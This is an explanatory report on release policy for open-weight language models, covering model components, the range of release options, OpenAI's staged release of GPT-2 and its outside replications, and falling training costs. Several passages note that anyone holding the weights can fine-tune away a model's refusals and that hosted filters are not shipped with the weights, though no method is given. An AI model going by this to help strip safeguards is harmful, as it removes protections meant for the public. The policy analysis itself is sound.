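# Access Controls and Release Policy for Open-Weight Language Models

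## What is released when a language model is released?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its abilities come from its weights, the numbers set during training. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen series and Meta's Llama series. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on servers under its developer's control, and people can use it only through a service.

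A developer's release policy sets out who gets which parts of a model, and on what terms. Access controls enforce that policy, and include user accounts, application forms, licences, usage limits and keeping the files private. Release policy became a public dispute in 2019, when OpenAI held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2. The issue has grown more pressing since, because open-weight models have come close to the best closed ones. Supporters of open release cite its benefits for research, competition and privacy, while critics worry about misuse that nobody can monitor or stop.

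### The parts of a language model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models and a clear example of what a release involves. Its architecture specifies how many layers of simple processing units the model has, how they connect, and what each layer does to the numbers passing through it. *Kimi K3*, the model card in which Moonshot AI describes the model, lists 93 layers. Nearly all current language models use the transformer architecture, whose "attention" mechanism gives the most weight to the parts of the text that matter at each point in the calculation. Code turns the architecture into a running program, and further code handles the training.

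Without the weights, a model's architecture and code would produce gibberish. The weights are the strengths of the connections between the model's units. K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, though it uses only 104 billion for any one piece of text. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, a little over half a byte per weight, because Moonshot stores the weights in a four-bit format. A saved file of weights is usually called a checkpoint. Anyone with the checkpoint, the code to run it and enough hardware has the model.

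To generate text, software splits the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens. The model calculates the probability of each one coming next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again. This loop produces essays and working computer programs.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of making a model. The weights start as random numbers. The training code runs the model on real text, takes the probability $p$ that the model gave to the actual next token, and computes an error of $-\log p$. The error is about 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01. The code then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the error, and repeats this across a huge collection of text. *Apertus* (2025) reports using 15 trillion tokens to train a Swiss model with 70 billion weights. According to the *International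 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

Fine-tuning means training an existing checkpoint further on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and to add safeguards such as refusing to help with a weapon. Anyone else who has the checkpoint can fine-tune it too, whether to adapt it to legal drafting or a minority language, or to remove the refusals. A related shortcut, distillation, trains one model on the outputs of another. It requires only those outputs, so it can work on closed models as well.

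The training data is another separate part. Nobody needs it to run the finished model, but it matters a great deal to people who want to understand why the model behaves as it does or to repeat the training.

Finally, publishing a model's weights does not release the service built around it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Filters that block harmful requests or answers usually belong to the system, so they are not released with the weights. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied the release of two open-weight models in August 2025, warns that companies may have to build extra safeguards to match those around OpenAI's hosted products. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would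 be building the systems.

### From fully closed to fully open

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options on a six-level scale, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. More open releases let outsiders audit and study more, but the developer can contain less. Bengio and colleagues use a similar seven-level scale, and the version below borrows from both. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model.

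| Release option | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read whatever the developer publishes about the model | Everything | Gopher (DeepMind), as first announced |
| Hosted access | Query the model through an app or website | Monitor, filter, limit, update, withdraw | ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
| API access | Query it from other software; sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's servers | Monitor, filter, limit, update, withdraw | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
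| Gated download | Run, inspect and modify a copy; passing it on may break the terms but is easy | Choose who receives the file; enforce the terms in court | LLaMA 1 (Meta) |
| Open weights | Run, inspect, modify and redistribute, within the licence | Publish newer versions; enforce the licence in court | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |
| Open source | All of that, and also study or repeat the training | Publish newer versions | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

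Solaiman also counts staged release as a separate level, though it is really a schedule. The developer publishes a model in steps, by size or by group of users, and studies the effects between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, and it ended up downloadable.

Hosted and API access are forms of what the researcher Toby Shevlane named structured access: people use the model through a controlled service and never receive the weights. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the idea, the developer can then enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. Outsiders can still learn some things about the model. The research collective EleutherAI, for example, ran tests through the API to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which OpenAI had not disclosed. But outsiders cannot inspect the model's internal calculations, which some research on how models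 work requires.

In 2026 a US Commerce Department export-control order forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline (Stanford HAI, *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, 2026). Anthropic could withdraw them because people were using them through a service. A similar order to Moonshot could have shut down the company's own K3 service, but every downloaded copy could have kept running.

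*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends gated download, in which only credentialed researchers get the weights, for models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. Solaiman doubts that gates work as a technical mechanism, because researchers move in the same circles and a developer cannot see whether they share passwords or send each other the weights. She still thinks a gate does some good as a barrier. The leak of Meta's LLaMA 1 weights in March 2023 supports her doubts more than it supports the value of a barrier. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites the leak as evidence that restrictions on who may have a model's weights are hard to enforce, and that such weights may in effect be public.

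The steps on the scale are very unequal in size. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) distinguishes between releases before and after the weights become public. Before that point, a developer can change filters, cut off users, watch for abuse or shut the model down. Afterward, Zhang writes, none of these interventions exist. This is slightly too strong, because many people run open-weight models through commercial hosts. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a specialised host knows which models it is serving, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with it. Seven providers were already offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter when Willison wrote about it on the day its weights came out. However, such monitoring would depend on every host's cooperation and would miss anyone running the model on their own machines.

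### Open weights and open source

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not count every downloadable model as "open source", although people often use the term that way. Its Open Source AI Definition, published in 2024, requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, without asking permission. To exercise those freedoms, they need the preferred form for making modifications, which for ordinary software is the source code. For a trained model, the definition lists the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

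The definition's data requirement is a compromise. A developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot legally share, and say where to obtain whatever is public or for sale. It does not have to release the data it cannot share. A model can therefore qualify as open source even if no outsider could assemble its exact training set.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates whether the licence allows free use from how many of the parts a developer has released, a distinction that the word "open" tends to blur. The Linux Foundation backs the framework, which covers 17 components in three cumulative classes. The entry class, Open Model, includes the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training, running and evaluating the model. Open Science adds the datasets, the code that prepared them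 and checkpoints from intermediate stages of training. Every part needs a suitable licence, and a release with restrictions on acceptable use does not qualify for any class.

Writers still label the same release differently. BLOOM, built by more than a thousand researchers, came with its data and code but under a licence restricting some uses. Solaiman classes it as fully open, Bengio and colleagues place it one step below fully open, and White and colleagues call it only "source-available". Moonshot avoids this confusion. Willison noted that its K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, and that the company consistently says "open weight" rather than "open source".

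Some releases include everything. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) traces the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute, through versions released in February 2024, November 2024 and November 2025, with training data, code and evaluation tools alongside the checkpoints. Apertus is also fully open, though access to its latest version is gated. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the models carry the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but users must record their agreement to an acceptable-use policy before downloading them.

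James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), argued in August 2026 that the parts left out of a release matter enormously. A person with the weights can run the model privately but cannot see how its makers built it or what they trained it on. "That's not an open model," he told Stanford HAI. "That's open distribution." His institute wants developers to meet the Open Science class, but he would accept a documented, auditable account of the training data in place of the data itself, which is less than the framework requires. Without either, he says, outsiders cannot study how training data shapes a model's cultural assumptions or check how fairly the model represents different groups.

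Landay's scientific argument has good support. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers need the training data to test whether a model amplifies bias, by comparing the bias in its outputs with the bias in the data, and to find out whether test questions leaked into training and inflated the scores. The Open Source Initiative goes further and says that open weights limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". That seems wrong, or at least badly put, because fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The definition is also still under discussion, and the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announced a series of meetings about its future.

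The weights matter far more than the other components for controlling what people generate. Someone who wants K3 to write phishing emails doesn't need its training data. Releasing the data and training code has a slower effect, because they help a well-funded outsider train a comparable model even if the original weights stay private. Solaiman observes that this is one reason developers withhold them.

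### Why publication is final

Weights are stored as files, and copies keep working whatever happens to the original. A developer can delete its own upload and ask Hugging Face or GitHub, the main sites for sharing models and code, to remove others. Bengio and colleagues think such removals significantly hinder casual wrongdoers. But a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere, and users can send the weights directly from one computer to another, with no central site to take down.

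The developer of a closed model can fix a dangerous flaw for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but people may not adopt it, and the flawed version remains available to anyone who prefers it. When OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, it said that determined attackers could fine-tune them for harm and that it would be unable to add protections or revoke access.

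*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close it again. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, co-wrote the document, so advocates and critics of openness agree on this point. Weights can also become public before the developer intends. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Weights could also be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

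An irreversible release is not necessarily harmful. The harm depends largely on the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technology already pose. The same comparison applies to a decision to withhold. A developer that keeps its weights private controls only one model, and a person who wants a particular text may be able to get it from a rival's model, a distilled imitation, or a model that others have rebuilt using published methods. Limits on release may therefore not control what people generate.

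## What happened when OpenAI withheld GPT-2?

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early test of whether a developer can stop a model's abilities from spreading by keeping the model private. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, chosen from links that Reddit users had voted up. Unlike earlier models, it could continue a prompt in fairly coherent prose for a page or more, but it also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit and did worse on technical ones.

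OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 grew out of staff playing with the model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who remembered people telling him not to release it before the US midterm elections of November 2018. A few weeks later, he was in an airport, generating fake news about Theresa May and posting the results to colleagues.

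OpenAI had motives besides fear of misuse. The same employee told Shevlane that withholding was partly symbolic, meant to get researchers used to caution before models became dangerous enough to need it. OpenAI's staff also wanted to be the first to frame the subject of text generation, which they expected others to start talking about soon. In January 2019 Google researchers had published a post about a related model that listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting applications.

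### Four releases in nine months

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights, along with a technical paper and code for generating text. (OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million, and later revised them to 124, 355 and 774 million.) It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for example in fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing.

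OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that some researchers could already reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many organisations would reproduce it at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

Most language researchers who responded publicly disliked the decision. Some called it a publicity stunt. Others complained that journalists got access to the model before scientists did, or pointed out that GPT-2 was an incremental improvement on published work. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai set out the case for release because he thought it had received little careful attention, though he did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model. The online magazine The Gradient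 ran essays on both sides. One of them, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the comparison with Photoshop, an older tool for faking media, on the grounds that fakes had never been so easy to make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

In May OpenAI published the version with 355 million weights and adopted the term "staged release". It judged that this version carried a higher risk of misuse than the smallest model but a substantially lower one than the largest, and believed that many others could already train an equivalent. It had also considered how much human effort misuse would still require, how soon others might publish, and how much demand there was for beneficial uses. OpenAI also released about 250,000 sample texts for each model size and sampling setting, including the sizes it was still withholding, so that outsiders could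 study the larger models' output without having the models.

The 774-million-parameter version followed on 20 August. By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and was somewhat reassured that none had published a full-size copy. But researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. In its release announcement, OpenAI wrote that such results made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. It planned to publish the largest version within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model led it to reconsider.

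Neither did, and OpenAI released the full model on 5 November. It acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It also cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse and said the full model's output was only slightly more credible than the previous version's. The senior employee told Shevlane that the prevalence of similar models had also contributed to the decision.

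### What OpenAI learned between the stages

A staged release is better than a plain delay only if the developer learns something between the stages. OpenAI's two main sources of information were outside researchers with early access and its own monitoring for misuse.

OpenAI gave four institutions access to the larger models under a non-commercial legal agreement that barred them from sharing the models or using them outside the agreed project. Cornell studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. The Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at extremist uses. The University of Oregon worked on measuring bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect text from GPT-2 after the model was fine-tuned on a specialised subject.

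Cornell's later survey asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a ten-point scale. The 355-million model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the 1.5-billion model 6.91. OpenAI treated the 0.19-point difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. That was reasonable for this release, since the 774-million version was already public and the full one was barely more believable. But the 774-million model, which OpenAI had released in August, scored 0.65 points higher than the 355-million one, so the survey did not support the August release in the same way. A credibility score also doesn't measure persuasion. A reader can find an article plausible without changing any opinion, and a propagandist may care more about producing a lot of text cheaply than about its quality.

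The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. Each resulting model could write propaganda for its ideology. This showed that a group with the weights could specialise the model for misuse, but not that any extremist group wanted to, or that the output would recruit people more effectively than what such groups already write by hand.

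OpenAI monitored online forums for evidence of misuse and sorted possible misusers into three tiers. The lowest tier consisted of people with little skill or money, who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier consisted of people with moderate programming ability who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier consisted of well-funded, highly skilled groups with long-term aims, including state-backed groups. OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or instances of anyone doing it. It added that it could not be aware of every threat.

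That caveat weakens the finding considerably for the top tier, because a state agency generating propaganda would have no reason to discuss its plans on forums, as amateurs do. The finding is better evidence for the lower tiers, but it has several possible explanations. GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be worth a spammer's effort, and OpenAI itself thought that misuse would become more likely as outputs became more coherent. The delay may also have helped, or nine months may have been too short for anyone to build a business on the model. It is hard to tell which explanation is right, because there is no comparison case in which OpenAI published everything in February and counted the abuses.

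The research effort was also small. In April 2019 a colleague on OpenAI's policy team alarmed the senior employee by pointing out that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" in having enough research to make good decisions. Shevlane thinks having so few partners was a weakness of the whole scheme, because outside researchers together have far more capacity to study a model than any one laboratory does. Researchers whom OpenAI did not admit had to wait for the public release or build their own model.

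### The people who built their own

Several others built their own versions of GPT-2. The first to cause a public stir was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody persuaded him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated that the project had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money, and said he had never used a transformer model before. He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had already released was about 80% of what he needed.

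Leahy could not have paid for the computing himself. Google provided it free through a programme for researchers and startups, and he later valued it at around $43,000. He had more or less given up because the machines he had been lent were too small, but when he mentioned to Google's team that he was trying to make GPT-2, they offered him a bigger one. OpenAI's secrecy had made the project more attractive to him. "It was much cooler to do something scary, you know?" he said.

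Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Within a day of his announcement, he spoke with Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, and two of the researchers behind GPT-2, who described the possible misuses in more detail than the company had published. He came away less sure but still inclined to release. He changed his mind after a second conversation, with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. Shlegeris granted that GPT-2 would probably do little harm, but argued that more dangerous systems would come later, and that by then researchers needed to be in the habit of letting one another delay a release without ridicule.

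On 13 June Leahy announced that he would not publish. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* he wrote that he still stood by most of his arguments, but that the matter "isn't just about GPT2". He did not want to break the norm the first time it was tested.

Leahy's restraint had less practical effect than it seemed to at the time. Tests showed that his full-size model was worse than even the smallest version OpenAI had published in February, so withholding it protected nobody. Some commenters on the forum LessWrong suspected that he found it easy to withhold the model because it had failed. That is a little unfair, since Leahy had invited objections before he knew how weak the model was. His failure suggests that replication is difficult even with most of the code, the right amount of hardware and a published description of the method. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington,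 thought that Leahy had trained on too little data and that another month and more money would have fixed the problem.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, succeeded in replicating the full-size GPT-2. On 22 August, two days after OpenAI had noted that no full-size model was public, they released OpenGPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, for anyone to download. They adapted the code of Grover, Zellers and colleagues' system for generating and detecting fake news, and kept most of its training settings. OpenAI had not published its dataset, so they built a substitute by following Reddit links, as OpenAI had. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that neither student had worked on language models before. On standard tests of how well a model predicts text, OpenGPT-2 generally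 scored slightly below OpenAI's largest version and above the second largest.

The $50,000 covers only one successful run. The students trained ten models in all, using around $500,000 worth of free computing from Google, though Gokaslan told Shevlane that most of it was wasted and that the first attempt turned out to be the best. Google's team asked them to publish quietly. According to Gokaslan, it wanted to show off Google's own chips, which for a while were by far the easiest way to train a model like GPT-2, but it did not want headlines about giving out dangerous computing power. So Google was paying for copies of a model that OpenAI was trying to keep scarce, mainly to compete with the chipmaker Nvidia.

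The students gave two reasons for publishing OpenGPT-2. They argued that if two newcomers could replicate GPT-2, many others could too, and withholding the model would not stop them. They also believed that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. The first argument is strong against keeping GPT-2 private indefinitely, but weaker against delaying its release, because publishing a copy gives the model to people who could not have replicated it themselves. A spammer who would never have raised $50,000 or found a sponsor at Google could use OpenGPT-2 the day it appeared.

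In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion weights that let the user choose the style and subject of the text. Researchers had cited the difficulty of steering GPT-2 as a reason to think it was harmless, so CTRL was arguably the better tool for propaganda. Salesforce consulted the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies and civil-society groups together, but not OpenAI's policy team.

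### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious user would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something similar to the full GPT-2. OpenGPT-2 appeared a little over six months after the February announcement. OpenAI kept withholding the full model until November, mostly to finish the experiment, although a near-equivalent was already freely available.

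The argument that the delay was worthwhile depends more on how other developers behaved than on what happened in those months. Hugging Face, a company publicly committed to open source, trained its own GPT-2 and said it would publish nothing bigger until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought the fears about fake news were exaggerated, but it released only a small version of its text generator, out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and published the code without the weights. Microsoft withheld a model with 17 billion weights in early 2020, after the staged release was over, and the OpenAI employee attributed that decision to the same concerns about text generation. In March 2019, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI had also held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss publication norms. The guests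 did not agree on whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing research, but one senior guest left intending to look at adding such a check to their company's review.

Some companies lost little by withholding their models. Nvidia, for example, sells chips, so it gains when people train large models and has little to gain from giving them finished weights. Companies also withhold models for commercial reasons, which are hard to distinguish from caution after the fact. Even so, AI21 and Hugging Face had little reason to hold back except deference to OpenAI or a wish to avoid bad publicity, which suggests the February announcement changed what people expected of a responsible laboratory.

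Expectations bind only those who care about them. A large company's managers can block a paper, and its lawyers and press officers worry about the consequences. Shevlane notes that universities have little comparable power over their researchers, who produce more than half the papers at leading AI conferences and need publications to get jobs. Most of what was needed to build GPT-2 was already public, so a norm of delaying release had to hold across hundreds of institutions, and one group that rejected it was enough to end the delay for everyone.

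OpenAI came to accept much of this view. It conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, and in November it acknowledged that motivated people could replicate language models without any release. This conceded more than OpenAI had in February, when it expected copies but hoped to limit how many organisations would make them first. By August, two students had used a borrowed codebase to make a copy and put it online.

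OpenAI also made replication more likely by not giving GPT-2 to some researchers who wanted to study it. When Zellers's team asked for access, he recalled, OpenAI offered a demonstration version of a smaller model, without the weights or control over how it selected words, which was no use for their planned research. The team built Grover instead and published its training code. Gokaslan and Cohen, who had also wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it from OpenAI, based OpenGPT-2 on that code. A more generous partnership programme might well have delayed replication for longer, but more people would have held the weights, increasing the risk of a leak, as later happened with Meta's LLaMA 1.

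Probably nobody intended it, but withholding the dataset led to the students' substitute, OpenWebText, becoming a standard resource for training language models. Facebook used it to develop RoBERTa, which OpenAI then used as the basis for its own GPT-2 detector. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students*, OpenWebText was the most downloaded of 20,000 open datasets on Hugging Face in early 2023, with about 1.2 million downloads in February alone.

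GPT-2 is decent evidence about how copying spreads, because the copying happened, but it is much poorer evidence about safety. Staged release relies on inferring a larger model's risks from what people do with a smaller one. This worked smoothly for GPT-2 because each version wrote somewhat better than the last and none was very dangerous. If a model gained a hazardous skill only at its largest size, its smaller versions would have looked just as harmless. The 2019 trial therefore could not test whether OpenAI would have noticed a serious problem in time, or stopped if it had. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay in which Clark looks back on the decision and compares it to a trader's problem, in that a person can be right about what is coming and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

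The result also applies less to models that cost more to copy. Gokaslan estimated that someone willing to wait more than a month for training to finish, and to skip the experiments, could have trained an equivalent of GPT-2 in 2019 for under $10,000. He thought this made GPT-2 a bad candidate for staged release. Its successor GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an API, took far more computing to train, and a student could not expect a sponsor to pay for that as readily.

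## How much do open code and published weights cut the cost of building and running a model?

Training a language model as capable as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $40 in March 2026. But the record cost of a training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Open code, open datasets and published weights each remove a different part of the cost, and someone who only wants to use or adapt an existing model can avoid most of it.

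### What a developer pays for

A developer pays for training data, engineers, the computing used in pretraining, and later training, which includes fine-tuning and practice on problems with checkable answers. It then pays for the chips and electricity to run the model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a leading model, research staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%.

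Much of the computing goes to experiments that outsiders never see. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on research computing with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.AI's $216 million. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data and unreleased models. MiniMax and Z.AI, both Chinese, disclosed their total spending when they listed on the stock market, but all three shares are rough because Denain and Wu had to infer the cost of each final run from what was known about the model. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video generators.

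| Part of the cost | What others share | What is left to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Open datasets such as FineWeb | Specialist or private data |
| Engineering | PyTorch, Transformers, training and serving software | Adapting the code and fixing faults |
| Experiments | Papers and tested training recipes | Trials of anything new |
| Pretraining | A checkpoint | Nothing |
| Later training | A checkpoint that already follows instructions | Any further fine-tuning |
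| Running the model | Efficient serving software and compressed weights | Chips and electricity, or a host's fee |

Free software covers nearly every step of building and running a model. PyTorch calculates how to adjust each weight during training. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains working code for hundreds of architectures, so a programmer can load a checkpoint and generate text in a few lines. Frameworks such as Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed split a large model's training across many chips, and serving programs such as vLLM let many users share one running copy.

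The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives some idea of how much shared engineering helps. Contestants try to train a model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed error as fast as possible on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, reviewed all 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries multiplied training speed by 6.7, adapted techniques by another 3.0, and ideas invented during the contest by another 1.6. One contestant sped up training by 30% mainly by switching to a feature that PyTorch had just released.

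Large developers also use ideas from the contest. The speedrun produced Muon, a method of adjusting weights that Moonshot later used in Kimi K2 and Z.AI used in GLM-4.5.

In July METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. At that rate, a 31-fold improvement would cost about $860,000. The early gains were surely much cheaper than the late ones, so the true cost is probably well below that. On the other hand, the records leave out contestants' failed attempts. Anyone can now copy the resulting code for free.

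Open datasets also save developers the work of gathering and filtering text. Hugging Face's FineWeb contains about 15 trillion tokens, already extracted from web pages and filtered for quality, and a smaller version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps the pages that seem most educational. A student repeating the OpenGPT-2 project today could download one of these datasets instead of collecting web pages. But open datasets are a weaker substitute for the material that companies commission from experts or collect from their own users.

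### GPT-2 for forty dollars

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has retrained GPT-2 more cheaply several times. His current project, *nanochat* (2025), is a small, free codebase that covers every stage from splitting text into tokens to running a chat page in a browser. Its public leaderboard ranks changes by how quickly they produce a model that outscores the original GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning.

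The 2019 figure is an estimate from list prices. In a post that Willison quotes, Karpathy counts 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, which comes to $43,008. In January 2026 he passed GPT-2's score in 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100s, rented at about $24 an hour, for a total of $73. The cost fell roughly 600-fold over seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

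| Date | Training time | Approximate cost | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 168 hours on 32 TPU devices | $43,000 | OpenAI's original |
| 2024 | 24 hours on eight H100s | $672 | Newer chips and better data |
| October 2025 | 12 hours | $290 | First version of nanochat |
| 29 January 2026 | 3.04 hours | $73 | Methods from the speedrun |
| 2 February 2026 | 2.91 hours | $70 | Calculations in 8-bit numbers |
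| 5 February 2026 | 2.76 hours | $66 | More text per adjustment of the weights |
| 4 March 2026 | 2.02 hours | $48 | Nvidia's open ClimbMix dataset |
| 14 March 2026 | 1.65 hours | $40 | Changes found by an AI agent |

The last entry is the latest record, and RepoPilot's *karpathy/nanochat* (2026), an automated summary of the project, still listed it at the top on 21 June. Apidog's *Train your own ChatGPT* credits the improvement from 2.02 hours to 1.65 to experiments that an AI agent ran. So agents are doing some of the engineering, though people were still cheaper for most of it in mid-2026. In preliminary speedrun trials, METR estimated that agents were more cost-effective than people only for budgets below a limit somewhere between zero and $3,000.

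A simple formula, which Denain and Wu also use, separates the causes of the fall:

$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{number of operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that the software uses. The $73 run took 4.33 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, according to the documentation on Mintlify. An H100 can perform about 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, and the run used eight of them for 3.04 hours, or 24.3 chip-hours, so utilisation was about one half. Better hardware lowers the price of each operation at peak speed, better software raises the utilisation, and better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations.

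*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) applies this reasoning to the period from 2019 to 2024, when hardware became about ten times cheaper per operation. Karpathy's 2024 version needed about a third as many operations because it used better text and did not train repeatedly on the same text, as OpenAI probably had. Dividing $50,000, the upper estimate of the original cost, by 10 and then by 3 gives about $1,670. Karpathy's version actually cost $672, and Gundlach attributes the remaining factor of roughly 2.25 to better software.

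The later fall, from $672 to $73, is easier to explain because Karpathy used the same kind of chip both times. Rental prices dropped from about $3.50 to $3 per chip-hour, which cut the cost by a factor of less than 1.2. Improvements in algorithms, software and data cut the training time from 24 hours to 3, which accounts for the remaining factor of eight. Over both periods, hardware and its rental price made training about 12 times cheaper, and everything else made it about 50 times cheaper. Karpathy got most of those other improvements for free, as papers, code and datasets.

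This split is only approximate. Gundlach warns that some of his inputs could be off by a factor of four, mainly because OpenAI never said how many times it went through its data. He assumes ten passes and 100 billion tokens in total, which implies a dataset of 10 billion tokens, but Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* puts it at 4 billion. Estimates of the gain from software also differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* allows up to a 20-fold gain from software optimisation in language models generally, but a commenter on the essay argues for about twofold, because the share of a chip's peak speed that large training runs achieve has barely changed. Gundlach's residual for GPT-2 is much closer to the commenter's figure.

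The effect of data is the hardest to judge, because a dataset can raise a test score by resembling the test questions, without making the model better in general. The switch to ClimbMix cut training time by 27%, far more than the two changes before it, but part of that gain could come from ClimbMix's text resembling the questions in CORE. Gundlach raises the same possibility for FineWeb-Edu and the HellaSwag test.

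The $43,000 and $73 figures exclude the cost of failed attempts. For OpenGPT-2, the whole project cost ten times as much as one good run. Nanochat's users avoid most of that expense because Karpathy has already done dozens of trial runs and built the results into the code. A user sets the number of layers, and the program calculates the other settings.

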